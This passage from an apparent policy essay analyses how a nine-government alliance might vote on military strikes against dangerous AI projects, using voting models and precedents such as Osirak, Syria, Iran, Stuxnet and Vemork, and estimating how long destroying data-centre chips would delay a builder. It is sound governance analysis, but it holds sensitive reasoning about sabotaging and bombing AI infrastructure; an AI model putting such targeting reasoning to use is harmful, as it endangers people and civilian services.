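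These results depend on how well members can recognise dangerous projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments can probably see one another's projects well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. If each member recognised only half of dangerous projects, the six-vote rule would miss 75 per cent of them. Solo action would miss just 0.2 per cent, which is probably the best accuracy argument for it, though its false alarm rate would still be 61 per cent.

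### When members make the same mistake

Governments do not judge independently if they rely on the same intelligence. In October 2002 American agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

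Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. He claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories that produced germs for weapons. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let American agencies question him before the war. He later admitted he had made the story up.

In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the Security Council and said that four sources supported the account. One was Curveball, and another was a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator, so a listener who counted four witnesses would have been far too confident.

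French and German intelligence officials also believed that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, although their governments opposed the war. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, recalled President Chirac telling him that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other". If Western governments had voted on whether Iraq had such weapons, a large majority would probably have wrongly said yes.

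The most useful doubts came from people with their own expertise or access. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes for rockets rather than for enriching uranium. UN inspectors developed their doubts by visiting suspected sites.

Governments may now also share mistakes by using the same software. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. If analysts in nine capitals put the same data into the same model, their reports might match without being nine independent judgements.

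The effect on a vote can be large. Five of the nine founders in Forethought's proposal already share intelligence. Suppose these five always reach the same conclusion and are together no more accurate than one member was before, while the other four still judge independently.

| Votes needed | Harmless projects attacked: nine independent members | Harmless projects attacked: five share a judgement | Dangerous projects missed: nine independent members | Dangerous projects missed: five share a judgement |
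|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 41% | 0.00005% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 26% | 22% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 0.001% | 87% | 67% |

A simple majority now offers no protection, because the five partners can approve an attack by themselves and are wrong as often as any single government. If seven votes are required, at least two members outside the group of five must also agree, which cuts false alarms to 0.5 per cent and raises the share of threats missed by only about two percentage points.

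Complete agreement among five governments is an extreme assumption, since their analysts can read the same report differently. But the two alarmed members in the hypothetical could easily produce such agreement by circulating a finished assessment. If they shared the raw intelligence instead, the other seven could analyse it themselves. All their analysts might still believe the same false source, so the nine would also benefit from evidence that the two had not collected, such as inspection results.

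### Voting yes without being convinced

So far, we have assumed that each member votes for an attack only if its own evidence alarms it. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* why members might vote differently. On a jury that must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that if everyone else is voting guilty, they have probably seen strong evidence, and so vote guilty too. If several jurors reason this way, the jury can convict a defendant whom most jurors privately think innocent.

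In the nine-member example with independent judgements, suppose that half of reported projects are dangerous and that attacking a harmless project is as bad as missing a dangerous one. In the model's equilibrium, unanimity then produces more of both mistakes than the six-vote rule. Under unanimity, a member that sees no danger still votes for an attack 77 per cent of the time, and the alliance attacks 12 per cent of harmless projects and misses 35 per cent of dangerous ones. Under the six-vote rule, a member that sees no danger votes for an attack only 17 per cent of the time, because its vote can decide the outcome when three others are also opposed. The alliance then attacks 1 per cent of harmless projects and misses 5 per cent of dangerous ones.

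Real governments talk before they vote. Peter Coughlan argued in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) that jurors with similar aims will share their evidence honestly if they can talk before voting, and that this removes the problem. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory on groups of three and six people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Many subjects voted to convict against their own evidence under the unanimity rule, but the unanimous groups still convicted the innocent less often than the majority groups did.

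An alliance is a harder case than a laboratory jury because its members have different interests and hide their sources even from friends. The seven doubtful governments may know only that two partners with excellent spies are certain, and may be tempted to defer to them. To guard against this, every member could write down its own assessment, with a probability, before it learns what the others think. If eight governments then voted for a strike after recording that the project was probably harmless, the ninth would know that their votes were weak evidence of danger.

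### Which mistake is worse

The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous project compared with attacking a harmless one, and on how common dangerous projects are. Requiring one more vote prevents some false alarms but lets some real threats through, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it allows. If one reported project in ten is dangerous, the best thresholds for the nine independent members are as follows.

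| Missing a dangerous project, compared with attacking a harmless one | Best number of votes |
|---|---|
| Less than a ninth as bad | 6 or more |
| Between a ninth as bad and 4 times as bad | 5 |
| 4 to 146 times as bad | 4 |
| 146 to about 5,300 times as bad | 3 |
| About 5,300 to 190,000 times as bad | 2 |
| More than about 190,000 times as bad | 1 |

Unanimity is best only if attacking a harmless project is more than 400,000 times as bad as failing to stop a dangerous one, which is hard to believe when the dangerous project threatens everyone's survival. A better argument for a veto is that retaliation might fall on a member that voted no.

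Solo action needs a ratio of 190,000, which some people would accept. The ratio might be even higher if a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone and a false alarm would cost one company a data centre. But if a mistaken strike on a nuclear power carried even a 1 per cent chance of a war as bad as the threat it was meant to prevent, the ratio could not be above 100, and the best threshold would be four votes or more.

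The threshold should therefore rise with the danger of the measure. A mistaken embargo does relatively little harm, so two or three independent votes might justify one. A strike on a nuclear power needs more votes. These numbers apply only if all nine members judge independently. If five members share their intelligence, the alliance needs seven votes to make false alarms about as rare as four independent votes would.

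### What would settle the disagreements

The next year should provide a good deal of evidence about how long the warning period will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast, which extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data. Todd expects the company's AI to lead its research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If that happens and progress speeds up sharply, Abecassis's figure of days or weeks will look more plausible, but if progress stays near twice the old pace even with AI doing nearly all the research, Hendrycks and Khoja's figure of months or years will look safer to rely on. Governments could learn more now by reading the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena.

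The nine could hold exercises to find out how quickly they decide. They could give ministers a realistic report about an invented project, set a one-week deadline, and see how many reached a decision with the legal authority to carry it out.

The members could test their accuracy on real projects. Before a foreign developer releases a model, each member's intelligence agency could predict what it will be able to do and how much computing power went into it. After a dozen releases, the members would have rough error rates to replace the 10 and 80 per cent in the example. They would also see which agencies tend to be wrong together, and could weight those agencies' votes accordingly. Barnett and Scher ask how long different countries would need to build a data centre or reach a given level of capability, a related question that governments could study now.

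The same exercises could test Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory. The organisers could give some ministers evidence that the invented project was harmless, then count how many of them voted to attack it anyway once they believed everyone else would.

No exercise could settle how much worse it is to miss a threat than to attack a harmless project, because that is partly a question of values. The answer also depends on whether attacks work. If a strike would delay a dangerous project by only a few weeks, the alliance loses little by not launching one.

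## What attacks on nuclear sites and data centres have achieved

Governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran to keep those countries from building nuclear weapons, and in March 2026 Iran hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. These attacks are the best available evidence of how much time an alliance could gain by striking an AI project. They also show who bears the consequences when a government attacks without its partners' consent.

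### How Israel decided to bomb Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israel spent the next five years trying to stop the sale. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Ford lists about a dozen approaches to France and appeals to Italy, West Germany, Iran and the United States. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, damaged the reactor's cores in southern France before they could be shipped.

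Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to bomb the reactor but needed his ministers to agree. An intelligence report that Iraq might start making small nuclear weapons within a year helped prompt the debate, according to Time's *Attack*. Other estimates were five to ten years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and two other ministers objected that an attack would damage relations with Washington, while Ariel Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir supported Begin. The heads of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and of Military Intelligence also opposed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*.

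On 14 October 1980 Begin still wanted more talks with French and American diplomats. Soon afterwards, Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting, and the cabinet approved the attack in principle. The 30-kilogram figure may have been too high. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) puts France's 1980 shipment at about 12 kilograms. Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can’t fly solo in Israel to attack Iran* reports that only one minister held out in the vote, so some of the earlier objectors had presumably given way.

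The dissenters still delayed the attack. Begin cancelled a February date after Yadin objected again, and dropped another in March. In May the ministerial committee let him choose the date. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, then objected to the timing, which Time reports led to another postponement. But according to army notes in The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021), the last delay came when the army postponed the raid by a week from 31 May because Begin was about to meet President Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

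Begin also had electoral reasons to care about the date. He had trailed Peres in the polls in May, and his party won the election three weeks after the raid. Ford concludes that domestic politics largely determined the timing. If the nine governments approved a strike in principle and let one leader decide when to launch it, that leader could also be tempted to time it for domestic political gain.

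### What Washington knew

Israel did not tell the United States when it would attack, but American officials had known for almost a year that it might. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), written two days after the raid, the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, reminded Washington of the warnings he had sent. In July 1980 Begin had asked him to pass on a personal appeal to President Carter to stop further uranium shipments. Lewis reported at the time that a strike within six months was possible. When he brought back a reassuring answer in August, Begin replied that Israel "does not intend to rely on promises".

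In December, Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts largely agreed about how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got, but that hasty action would be a severe setback for peace in the Middle East. The two governments had nearly the same evidence and still disagreed about what to do, so sharing the raw intelligence might not be enough to persuade the seven doubtful governments.

Lewis had recommended updating Begin every two or three months and briefing the incoming Reagan administration. Neither side raised the subject with the other again, and Lewis suspected that the new Secretary of State had never seen his reports. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* suggests that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent. NATO also treats silence as consent, but only to a written proposal with a deadline. Reagan's officials had no such proposal and apparently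 did not know that Begin might be waiting for an answer.

The warnings became awkward after the raid. Douglas Feith sent Reagan's national security adviser a draft memorandum for the president (*Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, 1981). The draft advised Reagan to choose his public words carefully, because Israel might otherwise respond with "accurate contradictions".

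### The strike and the response

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by F-15s, crossed Jordan and Saudi Arabia and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. All the aircraft returned. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) reports that the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

On 19 June the UN Security Council voted unanimously to condemn the attack. Its *Resolution 487 (1981)* called the raid a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the system of nuclear inspections, which Iraq had accepted and Israel had not. The Council said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it set no sum for the redress and imposed no sanctions. Begin announced that his government "condemns the condemnation", as JTA's *Begin Cabinet Assail Council for Condemnation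 of Raid on Iraq* reported.

The United States had voted for the resolution, but only after making sure it would do Israel little harm. On 12 June Reagan had approved a plan by his Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *The Osirak Air Raid*. Washington also held back a few F-16s Israel had ordered, then released them within months.

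The raid harmed the United States more than this mild response suggests. Sadat had met Begin three days earlier and had to deny colluding with him. The raid also disrupted talks on a standoff between Israel and Syria in Lebanon, and American intelligence concluded in July that it had, on balance, damaged American interests. In September 1982, IAEA member states voted at their annual conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States had never agreed to the raid, but it defended Israel. Its delegation walked out, and the country did not fully return to the agency until February 1983, as the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* recounts.

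### Whether the raid stopped an Iraqi bomb

Dick Cheney, the American Defense Secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. Like many people, he believed Iraq would have had nuclear weapons by then without the raid. Reiter disagrees, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The table shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kilograms of plutonium, enough for the most advanced kind of small bomb, under different estimates of the reactor's output. Jeremy Tamsett wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid.

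| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians at the site and from international inspectors, who were due to visit as often as every two weeks. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. This would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld.

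Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could shut the inspectors out. It had done so for several months after Iranian aircraft bombed the site in September 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed and could still reach the uranium. But Lewis told Begin in December 1980 that the technicians still in the Baghdad area had no access at the time, although they believed nobody had tampered with the uranium. Inspections may therefore have been less reliable in wartime than Reiter suggests.

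After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison, told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and ordered him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam's remark to Jafar is good evidence that the raid was one reason for this growth, though the programme might have grown anyway.

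*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes from newer Iraqi sources that Iraq had no secret weapons programme before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, and that the raid, which was meant to keep Iraq from building a bomb, led it to start such a programme. Reiter, by contrast, writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. His source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability several others have questioned.

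Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. By destroying the reactor, Israel had forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the uranium route was harder and slower. But Reiter thinks that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not worked out how to design a bomb by 1991 on either route.

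By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and planned to build 1,000. One former inspector estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel's supporters can fairly say that the raid closed off the plutonium route, but it is much harder to show that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by ten years.

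The raid also made Iraq harder to monitor. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was destroyed while the new programme went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can therefore give the attacker a false sense of security.

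### Syria in 2007

Israel's next attack on a reactor seems to have worked better. In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building one at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. It was a gas-graphite reactor, the type Iraq had first asked France for, which makes plutonium much more efficiently than the type Iraq got. No inspectors were monitoring it.

This time Israel consulted Washington. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) reports that Vice President Cheney wanted to destroy the Syrian reactor, but the Defense Secretary, the Secretary of State and the national security adviser opposed this. President George W. Bush told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that the United States would not attack and that he expected Israel to show restraint. Israel bombed the reactor anyway, on 6 September. Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel’s Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019)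 recounts that Bush did not reprimand Olmert and offered support in case Syria retaliated.

Bass compares four Israeli decisions to use force, in 1956, 1967, 1981 and 2007, and finds that consulting Washington did not always win its agreement but did limit its anger. Consultation can therefore help a government attack without wrecking an alliance, but the partner's objection may have very little effect on whether the attack goes ahead.

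Syria did not retaliate for Israel's raid on its reactor. Israel stayed silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to ignore it. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. It had depended on foreign help to build the first one, and civil war broke out in 2011. The case suggests that a strike can stop a programme if it destroys the only important site and the builder can't easily replace what it has lost.

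### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had several nuclear sites and thousands of trained people, and had been enriching uranium for years. Israel began bombing the country on 13 June 2025 and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June and hit three sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, built deep under a mountain. The fighting stopped two days later.

President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. In an early assessment that soon leaked, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated that the delay was closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within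 months.

These estimates differ partly because rebuilding a whole industry takes much longer than getting a few centrifuges running, and they don't all measure the same one. A country that already has highly enriched uranium may need only a few centrifuges. When the attacks began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and at the end of the year inspectors still could not confirm where the uranium was.

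In late February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, with AI systems helping to find and rank them. The two governments had aims beyond the nuclear programme, so the second attack does not prove that the first had failed. But if they had been confident that the first strikes had delayed the programme by several years, it would have been a weak reason to go to war again so soon.

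### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. At the start of March its drones hit facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. The drones started fires and cut off power, disrupting banking, payments, food delivery, transport, logistics, and government and business systems. Buzatu describes how widely the outages spread but not how long they lasted, so the strikes are better evidence of the harm to bystanders than of how long an attack can stop a data centre from working.

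Lawyers have debated whether the data centres were lawful targets, which is a separate question from whether Iran had a right to use force at all. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may strike a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must do everything feasible to check this first, and must treat the building as civilian if doubt remains.

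A data centre that helps an army choose targets might meet this test. Buzatu, drawing on an analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, finds no public proof that the AWS sites were doing so. Even if they were, Iran would have had to weigh the military advantage of an attack against the harm to everyone else who relied on them. Outsiders can rarely tell what a cloud data centre is running, because the provider can move work between sites and keeps its systems closed for security. Buzatu recommends that armed forces keep their computing separate from civilian services where they can, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre.

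The nine governments would struggle to meet this test. If they feared that a company would lose control of its AI, they would find it hard to name any military action its data centre contributed to. They would have a better case if the outside project belonged to an army, but they would still need to know which building held the training run and who else was using it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

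Like a nuclear programme, a frontier AI project depends on large sites and a few suppliers, which makes it easier to attack. The period in which a strike would achieve much may also be short. Israel wanted to hit Osirak before it started running, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. An alliance would want to act before the builder had trained a dangerous model and copied it elsewhere.

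Data centres differ most clearly from nuclear sites in that a trained model can be copied. The model consists of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. A builder with recent saved versions at another site might lose only hours or days of work in an attack. The closest nuclear equivalent is Iran's missing uranium, which Iran couldn't duplicate.

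A copied model still needs chips to run on, and a recursion would need a great many. The builder can replace lost chips if it can still buy them, or divert chips from serving customers. A large training run is harder to move than a website because thousands of chips have to work closely together, but a big technology company may have several suitable sites. The nine would therefore have to find and disable most of the builder's computing power, whereas Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Syria.

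Unlike the Osirak reactor, a data centre that hosts an AI project may also run services that banks and other organisations depend on. A strike might cut off those services, including for people in countries with no part in the dispute.

Only part of Reiter's argument about inspections applies to data centres. France could have stopped a weapons effort at Osirak by withholding fuel, because a reactor uses fuel up, but a chip keeps working for years after its supplier stops selling. Technicians from the supplier could watch a data centre as the French watched the reactor, but they would find it harder to recognise a forbidden training run than 1,200 movements of radioactive rods.

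### What a strike could be expected to delay

A strike on data centres would mainly delay new training and large experiments. The builder would keep its researchers' knowledge and any models it had already copied. The length of the delay would depend on how many chips the strike destroyed and how quickly the builder replaced them.

Suppose a builder's progress is proportional to the number of chips it has. If an attack destroys a share *s* of its chips and the builder replaces all the destroyed chips after *r* months, it loses *s* × *r* months of work. The figures in the table are for a project that does not finish before the new chips arrive.

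| Share of chips destroyed | Replaced after 4 months | Replaced after 12 months | Replaced after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 3.6 months | 10.8 months | 21.6 months |

A rich company that can still buy chips could realistically rebuild a data centre in four months, though that would be fast. Elon Musk's xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Two years is more plausible if an embargo holds, or if the attack destroys large electrical transformers, which can take that long to replace. A strike combined with effective sanctions could cause several times the delay of a strike alone.

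The delay is shorter if the project is nearly finished. A builder that needs one more month with all its chips can finish in two months with half of them, so destroying half delays it by only one month, however long the replacements take. The alliance would have to destroy nearly all the chips to gain much time.

The builder may also work harder afterwards, as Iraq did. Suppose a strike stops all work for six months, and the builder then works one and a half times as fast as before. If it was two years from its goal, it will now take 22 months, so the strike has brought the danger two months closer. If it was three months away, it will now take eight months, so the strike has delayed it by five.

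In this example, attacking a distant threat backfires, while attacking a close one gains a little time, though the builder might already have copied its work by then.

A limited strike on an AI project run by a major power or a large company would probably delay it by a few months. A strike that destroyed most of the chips, while sanctions kept out replacements, might delay it by a year or two. These estimates are untested, because no government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI training run. A small builder with one site and no way to buy more chips might never recover, as happened in Syria. A delay of a few months would help if the nine could use it to get inspectors in or complete their own safety work. Otherwise they would soon have to decide whether to attack again, and the project would probably be better hidden by then.

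## Whose help an attack needs and who answers for it

A second strike would need much the same help as the first. Bombers need an airfield and countries willing to let them fly over, and somebody has to keep new chips from reaching the builder. If some of this help can come from only one of the nine governments, that government can obstruct an attack the other eight have approved.

### A veto the treaty does not mention

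In April 1986 President Reagan decided to bomb Libya, which he blamed for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. Some of the aircraft he wanted to use were in Britain. Margaret Thatcher let them take off, on the understanding that the raid was self-defence and would hit targets linked to terrorism. France and Spain would not let the aircraft cross their airspace, so the pilots flew through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added roughly 1,300 miles each way. Days later, kidnappers in Lebanon killed two British hostages and an American in revenge.

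In 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and offered Turkey billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. The Americans invaded from the south later that month.

Governments can withhold intelligence too. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American attacks on them were unlawful. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the attacks continued.

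None of these refusals prevented an attack, though Turkey's forced the Americans to change their war plan. A government has a real veto only if the attackers can't replace what it withholds. They can often find another runway, but nobody else can supply ASML's machines, so a refusal is probably more likely to stop an embargo than a strike.

They can still matter a good deal. In the earlier example, where each of the nine members independently recognises 80 per cent of dangerous projects, the alliance would act against 91 per cent of them under a six-vote rule. If three particular members also had to help, the figure would fall to 50 per cent. With two members able to do each of the three jobs, it would be 85 per cent. Having a spare member for each job therefore makes the written rule matter more, but it also removes a check on members that have persuaded themselves too easily that a project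 is dangerous.

### Vemork

During the Second World War, Norwegians had a say in how the Allies attacked the Vemork plant in Norway, but only while the Allies needed their help. The plant made heavy water, which can help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Germany had occupied Norway, and the Allies feared it would use the heavy water to build an atomic bomb.

The American military favoured bombing the plant. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped design it and then escaped to Britain, objected. As the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017) explains, he warned that bombs could hit ammonia tanks and endanger the people of nearby Rjukan. They might also miss the heavy-water equipment, which was in a basement under concrete and metal. The British followed his advice and chose sabotage.

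Forty-one people died in their first attempt, which sent soldiers in by glider. In February 1943 nine Norwegians got into the plant and blew up the equipment without killing anyone. This stopped production for five months, according to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995).

The British had at first hoped for two years, but General Groves doubted it. According to his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025), he had General Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, propose to the British that the plant become a first-priority target for bombers.

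According to Njølstad and colleagues, American bombers killed 21 Norwegians on 16 November and barely damaged the equipment in the cellar. Tronstad had been right on both points. But the Germans stopped making heavy water there because they expected more raids, so the bombing achieved its purpose.

The Norwegian government in exile seems to have had little warning of such raids. When American aircraft bombed another site, Herøya, that July, nobody informed the Norwegian authorities in London, according to the chronology *July 1943*. In December, according to Secretary of State Hull's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Norwegian ambassador in Washington complained about two bombings that had badly damaged non-military sites. He blamed a lack of cooperation between the Norwegians and Allied forces and said his own side was not at fault. Hull thanked him and promised to tell the War Department.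 Hull's memorandum does not name the sites, but Vemork was probably one of them, because the U.S. State Department's *Representations by the Norwegian Government for obtaining materials to restore Norsk Hydro* dates the memorandum to a month after the Vemork raid.

Norway was also unsuccessful when it asked to import Swedish equipment to rebuild a bombed chemical plant belonging to the same company. The ambassador argued that the Americans had hit that plant by mistake. Washington still refused because it expected the Germans to benefit from the repairs and then destroy the plant when they left, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé to the Norwegian Government*.

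The Allies needed Norwegians again in February 1944, when saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany. The sinking killed 14 Norwegians and four Germans. The Allied command had decided beforehand that Norwegian deaths were "regrettable but necessary", in the words of PBS.

Tronstad knew the plant better than anyone in London, but the Allies never told him how heavy water could lead to a plutonium bomb, so he couldn't judge how many lives the target was worth. Germany had given up trying to build one by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack, and Njølstad and colleagues conclude that the operations had only a modest effect on its nuclear research. If one of the nine governments lends its hackers or airfields, it needs to see the evidence about the threat as well as the plan.

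### What Dutch ministers knew about Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, around 2009 and 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted making it. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that they had developed it together, starting under President Bush and continuing under President Obama. The United States needed Israel's help because Israel knew a great deal about Natanz. American officials also hoped that a share in the sabotage would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, so the partnership gave Washington some influence over what else Israel did.

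By Sanger's account, the partners later quarreled over the code. After the program spread far beyond Natanz in 2010, officials told Obama they thought the Israelis had modified it, and Vice President Biden reportedly said the Israelis had gone too far. Nobody has shown publicly who was to blame. Both governments had agreed to the operation, but they could still disagree about whether they had agreed to this version of it.

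The Dutch role came out in 2019, when Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that the CIA and the Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help, and that the AIVD had then recruited an engineer who got inside Natanz. In 2024 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified him as a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. It also reported that the Dutch intelligence services had not told the prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, or his cabinet about the operation, and had not known exactly what their partners intended to use.

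If these reports are right, the Netherlands had a practical veto, but no minister had the chance to use it. Similarly, an alliance's cabinets might still be debating sabotage while their own agencies were already helping with it. A treaty could require a named minister to approve any help in writing, though intelligence services that trust each other more than they trust their ministers might not always seek that approval.

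Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Some American officials told Sanger that the whole sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that it had done much less, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing. The security company Symantec reported that Stuxnet had reached about 100,000 computers by September 2010, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. It did little harm to most of these computers, but their owners had not agreed to the risk.

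### Bases for the war on Iran

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, several American partners had to decide whether to let their territory be used for the attack.

| Government | Its answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Withheld its bases from the opening attack, then on 1 March allowed American strikes from them on Iranian missile sites | A drone hit the British base at Akrotiri, in Cyprus, that night, and President Trump complained about the delay |
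| Spain | Refused the use of the bases at Rota and Morón | Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Declared in January that nobody could use their airspace or territory to attack Iran | Iran attacked both of them anyway |

When Britain changed its mind, Keir Starmer said the Americans could use the bases only for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which meant destroying missiles that Iran was firing at countries in the region. That gave Britain a legal argument it did not have for the first strikes, the collective self-defence of those countries. The limit is hard to maintain in practice, because a bomber from a British base that destroys a missile launcher frees another bomber to hit something else.

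The Gulf states' experience suggests that refusing to help with an attack may not keep a government out of it. Iran had American bases within reach and probably gave little weight to what the host governments had said about them in January.

### When helping is itself unlawful

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it.

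Under the Commission's commentary, the help must contribute significantly to the act, though the attacker need not have depended on it. Encouragement alone doesn't count as help. The helper must also intend to make the act easier. The article itself doesn't say this, and lawyers disagree about how much it adds to the requirement of knowledge. The helper answers for its own contribution, and not automatically for everything the attacker did.

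Lending a base can be more serious. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory for aggression against a third. A German court took such rules seriously in 2005, when it found grave legal doubts about the support Germany had given the invasion of Iraq despite publicly opposing the war. That support included overflight rights and the use of American bases in Germany.

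A government can also be responsible without helping. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. The same rule would apply to a state that knew an attacker was using a data centre on its territory for such acts.

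### If the alliance is an organisation

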